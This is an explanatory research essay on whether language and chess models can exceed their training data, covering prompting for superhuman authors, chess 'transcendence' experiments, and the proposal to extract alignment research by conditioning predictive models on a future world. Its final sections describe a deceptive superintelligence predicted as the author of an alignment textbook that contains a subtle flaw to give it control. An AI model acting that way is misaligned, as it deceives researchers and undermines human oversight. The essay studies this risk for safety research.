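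The new text sounds more confident but contains no solution. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the model made its best attempt or only predicted an article that claims success. They ran each prompt once, on a fine-tuned model that is now several years old, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs or what current models would write.

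### Telling a real improvement from a claim

When a prompt for a superhuman author produces better-looking text, the model may be using an ability it already had, as Codex did when prompted with correct examples. It may be imitating how an able author sounds, as in the alignment report. Or it may have gained an ability that no author in the training data had.

The Codex researchers consider a model to have an ability if some prompt can bring it out, or if fine-tuning can do so with far less data than the original training used. By this definition, a prompt can never add an ability, because success with any prompt shows that the model already had it. Testing whether the model has gone beyond its training data requires comparing its work with that of the best authors in the data, rather than with its own work under an ordinary prompt.

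Imitation is the easiest of these results to detect. If readers or grading models rate the text more highly but tests of correctness don't improve, the prompt has changed only the presentation. The tests should use problems published after the model's training cutoff, so that it can't have memorized the answers.

If correctness does improve, the next step is to check whether ordinary prompts can match the improvement. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time when the prompt describes a superhuman author and 5% of the time otherwise. A hundred ordinary attempts would include at least one solution 99% of the time, so the model already had the ability, and the description made it succeed more often. A model that never succeeds in 10,000 ordinary attempts probably has a success rate below 3 in 10,000 with ordinary prompts. Even then, correct worked examples or light fine-tuning might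 bring out the same ability.

Describing a superhuman author may also improve answers by making the model reason for longer. Hubinger and colleagues note that reasoning in steps lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve by answering directly. The improvement would be real, but it would come from the extra computation. To check for this, a researcher can allow every prompt the same amount of reasoning and include a prompt with an irrelevant persona. This check would have caught the misleading gains in Hu and colleagues' reasoning models.

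A useful test would be to request several levels of ability, from ordinary to better than anyone in the data, and measure correctness at each. If correctness stops rising at the level of the best author in the data while the text becomes ever more confident, the highest requests produce only claims of greater ability. If correctness keeps rising and passes the best author's results, the model has produced work better than any in its data. Nobody has a reliable scale for measuring this in essays and research papers. Chess has one, because records of games often list the players' ratings and a model can play against opponents of known strength.

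## Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

A chess player's rating is a number calculated from their results against other players. Beginners are rated around 500 and the best professionals around 3000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Researchers can therefore train a model only on games by weak players, have it play opponents of known strength, and check whether it earns a higher rating than anyone it learned from.

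### Training on games below a rating cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this experiment with human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each was a transformer with 50 million parameters that predicted the next character in the written record of a game. The models' input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

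Such a model chooses a move by drawing at random from its predictions, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicted. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels of known strength.

The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but neither exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

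Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until they make one serious blunder.

### A vote among players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the result as a hidden majority vote. Suppose five players face the same ten positions. Each finds the best move in eight of them, and no two players err in the same position. Four of the five therefore play the best move in each position, and a model trained on all their moves learns these proportions. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 80% of the time, as each player does. At a temperature near 0, it plays the most common move, which is the best move in all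 ten positions.

At a low temperature, a model can choose the best move even when the players it imitates find it less than half the time. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, and each has a different blunder that they make the rest of the time. A model trained on both players' games would give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%, so at a low enough temperature it would almost always play the best move. A model trained on only one of the players would almost always blunder, because it would give that player's blunder a probability of 60%.

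The theorem behind this assumes unlimited data, a model free to fit it exactly, and players who are all equally likely to have made the recorded move in any position. Write R for the average reward, such as the share of best moves. At a temperature of 1, the model's R is the average of the players' R, so it can't exceed that of the best player. The model beats every player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if

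R(always playing the most common move) > R(best single player)

Shared errors can make this condition fail. Suppose three of the five players make the same blunder in positions 1 and 2, while the other two err in different positions. Every player still finds the best move 80% of the time. But lowering the temperature raises the blunder's probability in positions 1 and 2 from 60% to nearly 100%. The model then finds the best move in eight positions out of ten, no better than any of the players. If one of the other two players made only one error, she would find the best move 90% of the time and beat the model.

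Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to outplay them because their errors weren't varied enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose, which supports this explanation but is only moderate evidence. The measurement left out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat, and better players may agree more often simply because they find the best move more often.

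The model's small size may be another reason. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model of the same size on 16 million Lichess games with an average player rating of 1690, which he judged to be above the model's ability. A model this small may be unable to play much better than 1500, however varied the errors in its data.

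Real games also differ from the theorem's setting because few positions after about move 15 occur more than once. The model can't tally the moves different players made in such a position, so it has to generalize from similar ones. The experiment suggests it does this well enough for the averaging to work. But as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out, removing errors isn't evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

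### Choosing among experts and combining them

Some of the same researchers later studied other ways for an imitator to beat its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text by simulated experts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't already know the facts. The paper calls the voting effect "skill denoising". With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

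Skill selection works even when most people share a misconception, provided that they rarely write about the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, so each averages 75% across the two fields. If each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time in both. It beats both experts without lowering the temperature. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires

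average over questions x of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a given x) − g(b given x)] > 0

Here r(a, x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a given x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. Roughly, the better expert on a question must also be more likely to write about it. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew.

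Skill generalization is harder because no single expert knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training texts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Having the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

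A model that combines facts in this way can answer questions that none of its sources could, which voting alone can't do. But the facts still come from the experts, and the model learned how to combine them from examples in its training data. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery.

### Inferring and changing a player's skill

The models in these chess experiments had no rating input, so there was no way to condition them on a higher rating. They may still have estimated the players' skill from the moves so far, since this helps predict the next move. Karvonen tested for such an estimate in his model, which also had no rating input. He trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a classifier trained on a network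 with random weights.

He then changed this estimate directly. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a small multiple of the difference to the network's activity should make it predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should make it predict a weaker player's. The table shows the model's score against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a win.

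| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random opening moves look like bad play, and the classifier labeled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The unchanged model therefore seems to have continued these games badly, much as Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Adding skill restored part of an ability the model already had. It helped only slightly in ordinary games, where there was less to restore. When Karvonen made the change too large, the model produced illegal moves and random characters.

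Models that take a player's rating as input also play below their ability when that rating is set low. Maia-2 predicts human moves from the position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at the highest. At every setting, simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy. Retraining only the output layer to give the best move at all settings raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

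A weak performance can therefore greatly understate a model's ability. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting, and used those solutions as the training targets. The experiment recovers the model's best play in these positions but doesn't test whether the model can play better than that.

### High ratings within the training range

Allie, a chess model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, takes a player's rating as a number between 500 and 3000. The program turns the rating k into an input by mixing two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play:

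input = w × weak + (1 − w) × strong, where w = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 2500 gives an input that is 20% weak and 80% strong. The training data were 91 million fast Lichess games, selected so that skill levels were about equally common where possible.

The researchers had Allie play people online. When they requested a rating of 2500 and had Allie always play its most probable move, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated about 2500, even though 2500 was within the range of ratings in its training data. This version combined a high rating label with the low temperature that had worked well for weak players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues conclude that neither the label nor the low temperature may be enough to match strong players.

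Adding search closed the gap. Before each move, the program explored possible continuations using Allie's predictions of moves and results, and it searched longer where a human would probably think longer. With search, Allie performed at 2528 against the same level of opposition. It had still learned only from human games, so the gain came from extra computation during play.

Strong players also calculate, and a model that predicts a move directly may not be able to reproduce that calculation. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found some evidence for this by adding Stockfish's analysis to Maia-3, a newer relative of Maia-2. The analysis reduced Maia-3's prediction error by less than 1% for human players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 22% for those rated 3000 or more. The larger reduction may also reflect that Maia-3 had less training data at that level, since few humans reach it and most of the unfiltered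 games came from chess programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged.

### Ratings above the training range

No published experiment appears to have given a chess model a rating above any in its training data and then measured how well it plays. The closest experiments measure how often a model predicts the moves of real players. Maia-3 accepts ratings from 0 to 5000, so a user could request a player rated 4000. But *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Maia-3 by its move predictions, and no human games exist at 4000 to compare it with. Carlson argues that Maia-3's rating input already loses its grounding at 3000 and above, where human players are rare.

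In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) describe a chess model that takes the rating from a written prompt. They used recorded positions to examine how the model's move probabilities changed with the requested rating. The training data contained no ratings below 600, and when the requested rating was far below that, the model partly returned to stronger play. They think this happened because they built the model on a strong chess network, and it reverted to that network's play when the request was far outside the training range. Because they didn't test the model in live games, the results don't measure its playing strength at any rating, but they do show that a model can stop following the requested rating outside that range.

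Averaging out errors can make an imitator much stronger than its sources when they are weak and make different mistakes. It added about 500 rating points for the cap of 1000 and 200 for the cap of 1300, but nothing for the cap of 1500. Once the temperature is close to 0, the model already plays its most probable move in every position, so lowering the temperature further changes almost nothing. The method therefore leads to one level of play, which depends on the data and the model, and a user can't choose a higher one. The improvement is also little evidence of how the model would respond to a rating of 2000 or 3500.

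A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment by training a model with rating labels on games by players rated up to 1500, then requesting ratings of 1500 and 2000 at the same low temperature. Averaging would help for both requests, so if the model played better at 2000, the higher request would be the likely cause.

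## Predicting research from a future in which alignment succeeds

A request for better work can describe a later author instead of a more able one. Researchers fifty years from now may be no more talented than today's, but they will have had more time, and their papers will contain results that nobody has yet. The proposal to get alignment research from a predicted future is based on this idea. It relies on a predictive model, which outputs likely observations given those it has received.

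Jermyn and Jozdien wrote about the proposal in 2022, partly in discussion with Evan Hubinger, James Lucassen and Johannes Treutlein. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credits the basic strategy to a writer known as Janus. Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and others gave a much longer account in 2023. They treat alignment research as one example of a hard task and expect other hard tasks to raise the same difficulties.

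### Cameras and the diamond

Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for any process that turns events in the world into data. A language model's camera includes the people who write text, the websites that publish it, and the developers who collect and filter it. To predict the resulting data, a model needs some representation of both the world and the camera.

The term comes from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In its main example, a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that makes the diamond appear to still be there. Someone who chose a security plan by its predicted image could therefore choose one that ends with an empty vault. Christiano and colleagues want to extract the model's internal information about where the diamond really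 is. Hubinger and colleagues ask what people could safely do with the model if nobody manages this.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes the model as a network of hidden states, only some of which affect the camera. Back inference means inferring which states probably led to an observation. The user can't set these states directly, so every condition is an observation conditional. For example, the user can require that the camera show an image of a diamond, but not that the diamond exist.

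This matters more when the good outcome was unlikely. Suppose the diamond has a 90% chance of staying in the vault for a year, and there is a 1% chance that a thief takes it and leaves a screen showing its image. Otherwise, the camera shows an empty vault. If the camera shows the diamond at the end of the year, there is a 99% chance that it is there. If the guards quit and the chance that the diamond stays falls to 0.1%, while the chance of a screen remains 1%, then seeing the same image means there is only a 9% chance that the diamond is there.

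In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn gave examples of permitted conditions. A user can require that a camera 10 km above New York would take a picture consistent with people walking in the streets, or that newspapers report that a lab has solved alignment. Jermyn saw no way to turn the lab's actually having solved alignment into an observation, so a user can't require that. A commenter pointed out that newspapers report what people believe, so the newspaper condition also fits worlds where the lab is mistaken, and Jermyn agreed. The harder alignment is, the larger the share of worlds with such reports in which the lab is mistaken.

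### From a five-year forecast to a 2,000-year textbook

In Jermyn's simplest version, the user asks the model to predict what the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, will contain in five years. This doesn't require any unusual event, so the model only has to extrapolate from the present. If the prediction is good, the user gains five years of progress. Jermyn accepts a small risk that a misaligned AI wrote some of the predicted research, and suggests a shorter period for anyone who thinks five years is too long.

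The user can also direct the research by adding the condition that researchers spent more of those years on the problems the user considers most important. Communities often change their priorities, so this makes the predicted world only slightly less likely. The user can also request a post in which researchers look back after five years and explain what they wish they had done instead. The user may disagree with them but could still learn a research plan's weak points without spending years on it. Jermyn would combine these requests, generating many possible futures and using the regrets from one round to direct the next.

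All three provide more breadth than depth. A thousand predictions of the next five years contain 5,000 years of community research, but no result in them builds on more than five years of new work. That may be enough if alignment divides into many separate problems, but the user needs a longer predicted history if it requires a long series of discoveries that each depend on the last.

The textbook prompt in Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* describes such a history. In 2000, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities and starts spending 2% of GDP on alignment. Governments control chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and computers run only approved software. These rules last for 2,000 years, and although some people break them, nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs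 that its methods work. Over the next century, other people build proof checkers under strict supervision and use them to verify the book, and independent researchers find no errors in it. The prompt ends where the book's text should begin.

The ban is meant to keep AI systems from writing the book, and 2,000 years should be enough for humans to solve the problem if they can solve it at all. Jermyn acknowledges that even 2,000 years may be too short. In that case, the most probable worlds that fit the description could be ones where the researchers are confused. As a check, he suggests generating several textbooks from scenarios with different dates, budgets and rules, comparing them, and testing their proofs with software the user has built.

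Comparing the textbooks should catch errors that vary between them, much as a majority vote removed the varied blunders of weak chess players. It is less useful against errors that the textbooks share, which are likely because one model writes all the textbooks.

The prompt also contradicts nearly everything in the training data about the years since 2000, when its ban begins. Jermyn later worried that models might be unable to predict altered pasts. For example, a model prompted with a world without an industrial revolution might still mention airplanes, because they are so common in its data. If models can predict only futures that follow from their data, every condition has to concern dates after the data end, which rules out the textbook prompt as written but leaves the five-year requests. Developers could instead train a model only on text from before the altered events, but Jermyn thinks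 a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little data.

### Predicting the world and not just the look of text

The proposal requires a model that represents the world well enough to work out what researchers would discover. A model that had learned only what research papers look like would produce a convincing paper with no new results.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that capable language models must represent a good deal of the world because what people write depends on their surroundings. A model that represented only the author, and not the events or people they were responding to, would predict the text badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events more roughly, because each added detail improves predictions less. *Taming Simulators* (2023) takes a related view, describing models trained on prediction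 as simulators rather than agents, though agents may emerge within their simulations.

The diminishing value of detail is also a reason for doubt. A correct proof and a subtly flawed one can share nearly all their words, so a model can predict most of a proof's text without knowing whether the proof is valid. Training gives only a slight reward for getting the remaining words right. The argument about surroundings doesn't settle whether a model has learned to tell valid proofs from flawed ones, so this has to be tested.

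*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers the possibility that the distribution behind text differs fundamentally from the world. Jozdien doubts this would be a serious obstacle, arguing that alignment research is unlikely to differ in kind from the math problems models can already solve. This is plausible for the parts of alignment that resemble mathematics but less convincing for the rest, because the training data contain many correct solutions to math problems and no accepted solution to alignment.

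### A later date or only a later label

Some documents in a model's training data are dated after the data was collected. These are stories, forecasts, and documents with mistyped dates, all written by people in the past or present. A model asked for a forum post from 2050 might therefore write what a present-day author would write under that date.

Hubinger and colleagues think that whether a model will predict a genuine text from 2050 depends on what it has learned about how its data is collected. If it has learned that collection stopped at a fixed time, it will treat such a text as impossible. But developers often train a model on text from one period and then fine-tune it on newer text, so a model might reasonably assign some probability to later data.

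Even a small probability that data collection continues until 2050 could be enough for the model to predict genuine text from that year. Suppose one document in ten million in the training data is a present-day text dated 2050, and that with continued collection, perhaps one in 20 would carry that date. If the model gives continued collection a probability of one in 500,000, a document dated 2050 is equally likely to be genuine or invented. At 1%, it is 5,000 times as likely to be genuine as invented. However, training gives the model no reason to keep this probability above zero, since every future-dated document it trained on was written before the cutoff.

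Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-3.5 models. When they asked for a text from the future, the model tended to write as someone living at the time of its training, and used "today" to mean that time rather than the requested date. They also asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates, even when nothing in the text tied it to a particular year.

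The model's judgments were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when dated 2100. It also accepted an article about midterm elections in years without any, and one about snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They had earlier included an example in which a future date seemed to improve a prompt, but removed it after these tests because the effect wasn't clearly real. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since these models are several generations old.

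A model that predicts only the present is less useful, because users can't get work that nobody today could plausibly do. A breakthrough dated today also needs an unusual explanation. The model might attribute it to a malign superintelligence, or might infer a world in which alignment research had started earlier or gone faster. Hubinger and colleagues are undecided whether predicting the present or the future is better overall, partly because the future may contain more dangerous AI systems.

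They suggest two ways to train a model to predict the future. The first is to present the training data in order of date, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. Its training would then mostly cover very short intervals. A model that reliably predicts the next minute could in principle repeat this until it reached the requested year, but five years take about 2.6 million steps. Even with an error rate of one in a million per step, the model would have only about a 7% chance of completing every step without an error.

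The other way is to use the proposed date and web-address labels and enter a future date at run time. The training labels would have to be genuine, so that the model does not learn that labels can be false. This avoids some of the ambiguity of a date in the text itself, which could be fictional. But 2050 would still be later than every label in the data, so the model would have to extrapolate, as it would if a chess model were conditioned on a rating of 4000. A developer could test this by training on text labeled up to 2022, requesting text from 2023, and comparing the output with what people wrote that year.

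### What newer models infer about the date

Later experiments show more clearly how language models represent time. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predicted *New York Times* articles from different months. The models had trained on the Pile, a text collection whose web pages ended in early 2020. The models' perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability, increased at that point.

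van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models also learn from ordinary text roughly when their data end. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether a past-tense verb was the more probable continuation. The first year for which present and future verbs became more probable counts as the model's implied current year. Across 13 models trained only to predict text, this was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

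Changing the implied year was difficult. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250, then asked it for the year directly and tested its verb tenses. The stated year was correct for 94.6% of the 351 target years, but the tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of matching tenses, at 53.3%, and its stated year was always correct. Size wasn't the only factor, because the tenses matched 36.2% of the time in the 2-billion-parameter version and 1.1% in the 9-billion-parameter version.

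Fine-tuning on altered dates worked only slightly better. The researchers added 200 to every year in one model's fine-tuning data. When asked for the year, the model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Of eight such models, only the one with a target year of 2029 used tenses that matched its target exactly. Editing the network's weights could change the tenses or the stated year, but no edit changed both.

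This is evidence against a simple version of the predictor picture, in which the date is a single hidden state that governs everything the model writes. Such a model would change its tenses as soon as it treated the stated year as the present. The models in this experiment could date a post 2050 and then write about 2040 as if it were still to come. The test is limited because a one-line statement of the year is much weaker evidence than a long prompt full of later events, and verb tense is only one small difference between periods. Still, the result suggests that asking a model what year it is won't show whether it is predicting the future.

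The order of training appears to matter more than a later instruction. OLMo2 was trained in two stages on different text collections, and its implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training text shifted in the same direction. This is encouraging for date-ordered training, but it shows only that newer text updates the year the model treats as the present, and the proposal requires the model to go beyond its newest text.

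A direct test would be to ask a model to predict research results that appeared after its training, then compare its predictions with the real results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a published cutoff date doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing later, because developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable. The true cutoff can be a few months after the stated one, and a system prompt can reveal recent information. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided that nobody has updated the system prompt since.

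Researchers could also try to make a newer model answer as if from an earlier date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models with written critiques of their answers to do this. An answer may say that an event was planned if people knew this by the chosen date, but not that it took place. A model trained this way might still use later knowledge without stating it, for instance when choosing which research directions to describe as promising.

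The test would also have to separate predicting what researchers study from predicting what they find. In 2020, it was fairly easy to predict that many papers in 2022 would be about larger language models. Predicting their results was much harder, and the proposal depends on that ability. Theorems and numerical findings would therefore make better test cases than topics or abstracts.

### Fiction and prompts

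Even with the right date, the model must also treat the user's description as a record of real events. Its training data includes novels, jokes and prompts that describe wonderful textbooks, and it may predict one of those instead.

The 2,000-year scenario is especially likely to look like fiction because the rest of the training data contradict it. It restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors in 2000, when ordinary processors already had millions. An alternate-history novel is a much better explanation for such a text than a change in the historical record. Hubinger and colleagues give the similar example of a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might treat as a scene from an animated film.

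For descriptions of the future, they again propose adding material that a joke would lack. The description could show the textbook still online on several later days, none of them April 1, and include cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. They expect that enough of these observations would solve the fiction problem.

The same additions may not stop the model from treating the description as a prompt. Suppose that prompts asking for such a textbook are 1,000 times as common in the model's distribution as genuine announcements of one. If every genuine announcement has signed endorsements, but only one prompt in 100 describes them, adding endorsements leaves 10 prompts for every genuine announcement. That ratio rises again once other users add endorsements to their prompts. A model that infers it is reading a prompt might add more instructions to it instead of writing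 the textbook.

One response is to make prompts indistinguishable from real records, for example by having a second model reject any that look artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Checking the two factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is extremely hard. A record from the future could contain the factors, but a user who doesn't know them can't put them in a prompt.

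They are more hopeful that a model will recognize that a text is a prompt and still predict what would follow if its contents were true. They are unsure whether training leads to this behavior, but they point out that developers need it for almost any practical use. Current chat models normally answer a question rather than extend it, but developers achieve this with fine-tuning, after which the model may no longer be predicting anything.

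Some recent chat models have mistaken real observations for invented ones. Google's Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 and often treated that date as the future. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning described the setting as an imagined future and the newsletter as fictional, partly because it doubted that GPT-5 was a real model. According to Storyboard18, Gemini 3 also told the researcher Andrej Karpathy that real news articles from 2025 were fabricated. It accepted the date after he switched on its search tool.

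These are individual reports about a fine-tuned model, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether it comes from predicting text. The consequences were often minor. *Gemini's hypothetical present* reports that Gemini treated a date in 2026 as a hypothetical scenario or a request for a forecast, but nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though only after a lot of extra reasoning. Still, a model that rejects true reports dated a few months after its training data ends might well reject an invented report from 2050.

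A strange condition can also affect the predicted people. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by generating interviews with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that his answers determined what a company did, and conclude that he was in a simulation. Some real people believe this about themselves, so the belief alone would be harmless, but it would become a problem if he started choosing his answers to influence whoever was reading them. Conditions that could plausibly occur in the real world make this less likely.

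### Enough ability and computation

The textbook proposal assumes a model that can work out the results of 2,000 years of research. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* called models that simulate entire worlds "Sci-Fi". The commenter asked whether the model was supposed to simulate economies, people, cells or molecules, and argued that no model could follow the whole planet accurately for any length of time. Prediction doesn't always require simulation, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the protein folds. But if the 2,000 years only served to set the right context for writing, the commenter saw no reason why the prompt would be safer than asking for the textbook directly.

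Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely, and that the model only has to predict observations as if they came from a simulation. It would need an accurate picture of how people think and basic physical facts, such as that human bodies are fragile, but not a model of individual cells. Another commenter doubted that anyone would be able to predict 1,000 years of history before dangerous AI arrived. Jermyn answered that the computation needed probably grows more slowly than the length of the history. A model that calculates each step in turn needs twice the computation for twice the time, but a better one can take shortcuts.

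Shortcuts work well when the result doesn't depend on the details in between. For example, a model can predict about 500,000 heads in a million coin tosses without simulating each toss. Research is different because the user wants the discovery itself. A model can leave out the politics and daily life of 2,000 years, but it still has to find a valid proof before it can write one down. AlphaFold could skip the folding process because it had learned from a large collection of known structures, and there is no comparable collection of solved alignment problems.

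Letting the model reason in steps gives it more computation for this search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the user then has to know whose reasoning the model is predicting, since the steps are only as trustworthy as the person or AI they imitate. They want to use predictive models safely for tasks slightly beyond human ability, a more modest goal than the 2,000-year textbook.

If the model can't find the results, it will probably still write a textbook with fluent chapters and invalid proofs. A proof checker would catch the bad proofs, but experts would have to check the rest. The five-year forum would be less demanding to produce, and much of it would be discussion that a model can imitate easily, but the model would still have to come up with any new results itself.

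Another problem is that a model able to do this work might arrive only after other methods have produced dangerous AI systems. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* therefore also recommends using weaker models earlier, for example to criticize ideas, expand drafts or suggest research directions, in the hope that some of the suggestions are useful.

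## Why the predicted author may be an AI

Even a model that could do the research and treated the user's description as real would have to infer who wrote the textbook. A careful human team and a deceptive AI could publish very different textbooks under the same title. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider the risk of predicting a misaligned AI a major challenge for the approach.

### From superb work to an AI author

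The argument begins with the claim that an AI is the better explanation for work beyond human ability. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The moves could be the same in both years, but by 2022 far more of the players able to make them were machines.

Mathematics went through a similar change in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the result passed a formal check in Lean, a language in which computers can verify proofs. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and claimed that they solved, or made significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI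 releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Independent mathematicians have yet to confirm many of the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

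In Jermyn's prompt, Alice has solved 47 open problems, and machines have checked her proofs. No human or AI had such a record in 2022. Training data that included news of the October release would describe an AI that comes close, but still no human who does, so a model trained on it would have more reason to infer that Alice is an AI.

An AI author could be honest, so the argument must also assume that some possible AI authors are misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor should always give some probability to a malign superintelligence existing now or in the future. That probability generally rises when the condition is something humans were unlikely to achieve. A model might therefore predict the writing of such an AI without having any in its training data, even before anyone has built one.

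The last premise is that a predictive model imitates whoever probably wrote the text, whether or not that author means well. If a deceptive AI is the most likely source of a complete alignment solution, an accurate prediction is whatever that AI would publish. This could be a method with a subtle flaw that gives the AI control once people use it. Even if a deceptive AI is only the second most likely author, a model that samples from its predictions will sometimes produce such a text.

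### What models infer about authorship

Hubinger and colleagues' own evidence was a single sample from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model. Given the title "The future of AI," the model wrote a short, bland essay that ended with a credit to "an AI writer." When they asked for the author right after the title, the model gave the name Sophia. So the essay itself may have made an AI author seem more likely, though a credit at the end of an article may also be more common in AI-written text. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to call itself an AI, and the researchers got different text when they later tried to reproduce the sample.

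Current models are much better at recognizing AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and which had supplied the ideas. On 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy for prose and 97% for ideas, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% and 54%. Among 9,687 English texts by humans, Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the prose of only one to an AI.

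The models mostly justified these verdicts by citing style and content. They treated hedged claims and openly stated morals as signs of an AI, and precise factual detail as a sign of a human. This is different from inferring that the author is an AI from work that is too good for a human.

One of Desai and colleagues' checks comes closer to the chess example. They changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. If the models had relied on how common AI authors were at the time, the later date should have led to more "AI" verdicts. Three of the strongest models changed at most four verdicts each on prose or ideas, no more than when they answered the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas to "AI" and one to "human." The style probably gave the strong models enough evidence without the date. The date would matter more for a proof in neutral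 notation that no human of the period could have found.

A model may also fail to use what it has inferred. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could separate German texts written by humans from those written by AIs, but the models' answers could not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AIs. By Bayes' rule, doubling the prior odds should double the odds in the answer. The models adjusted by less than this before fine-tuning, and most adjusted by more afterward, so real models may not follow the calculations below very closely.

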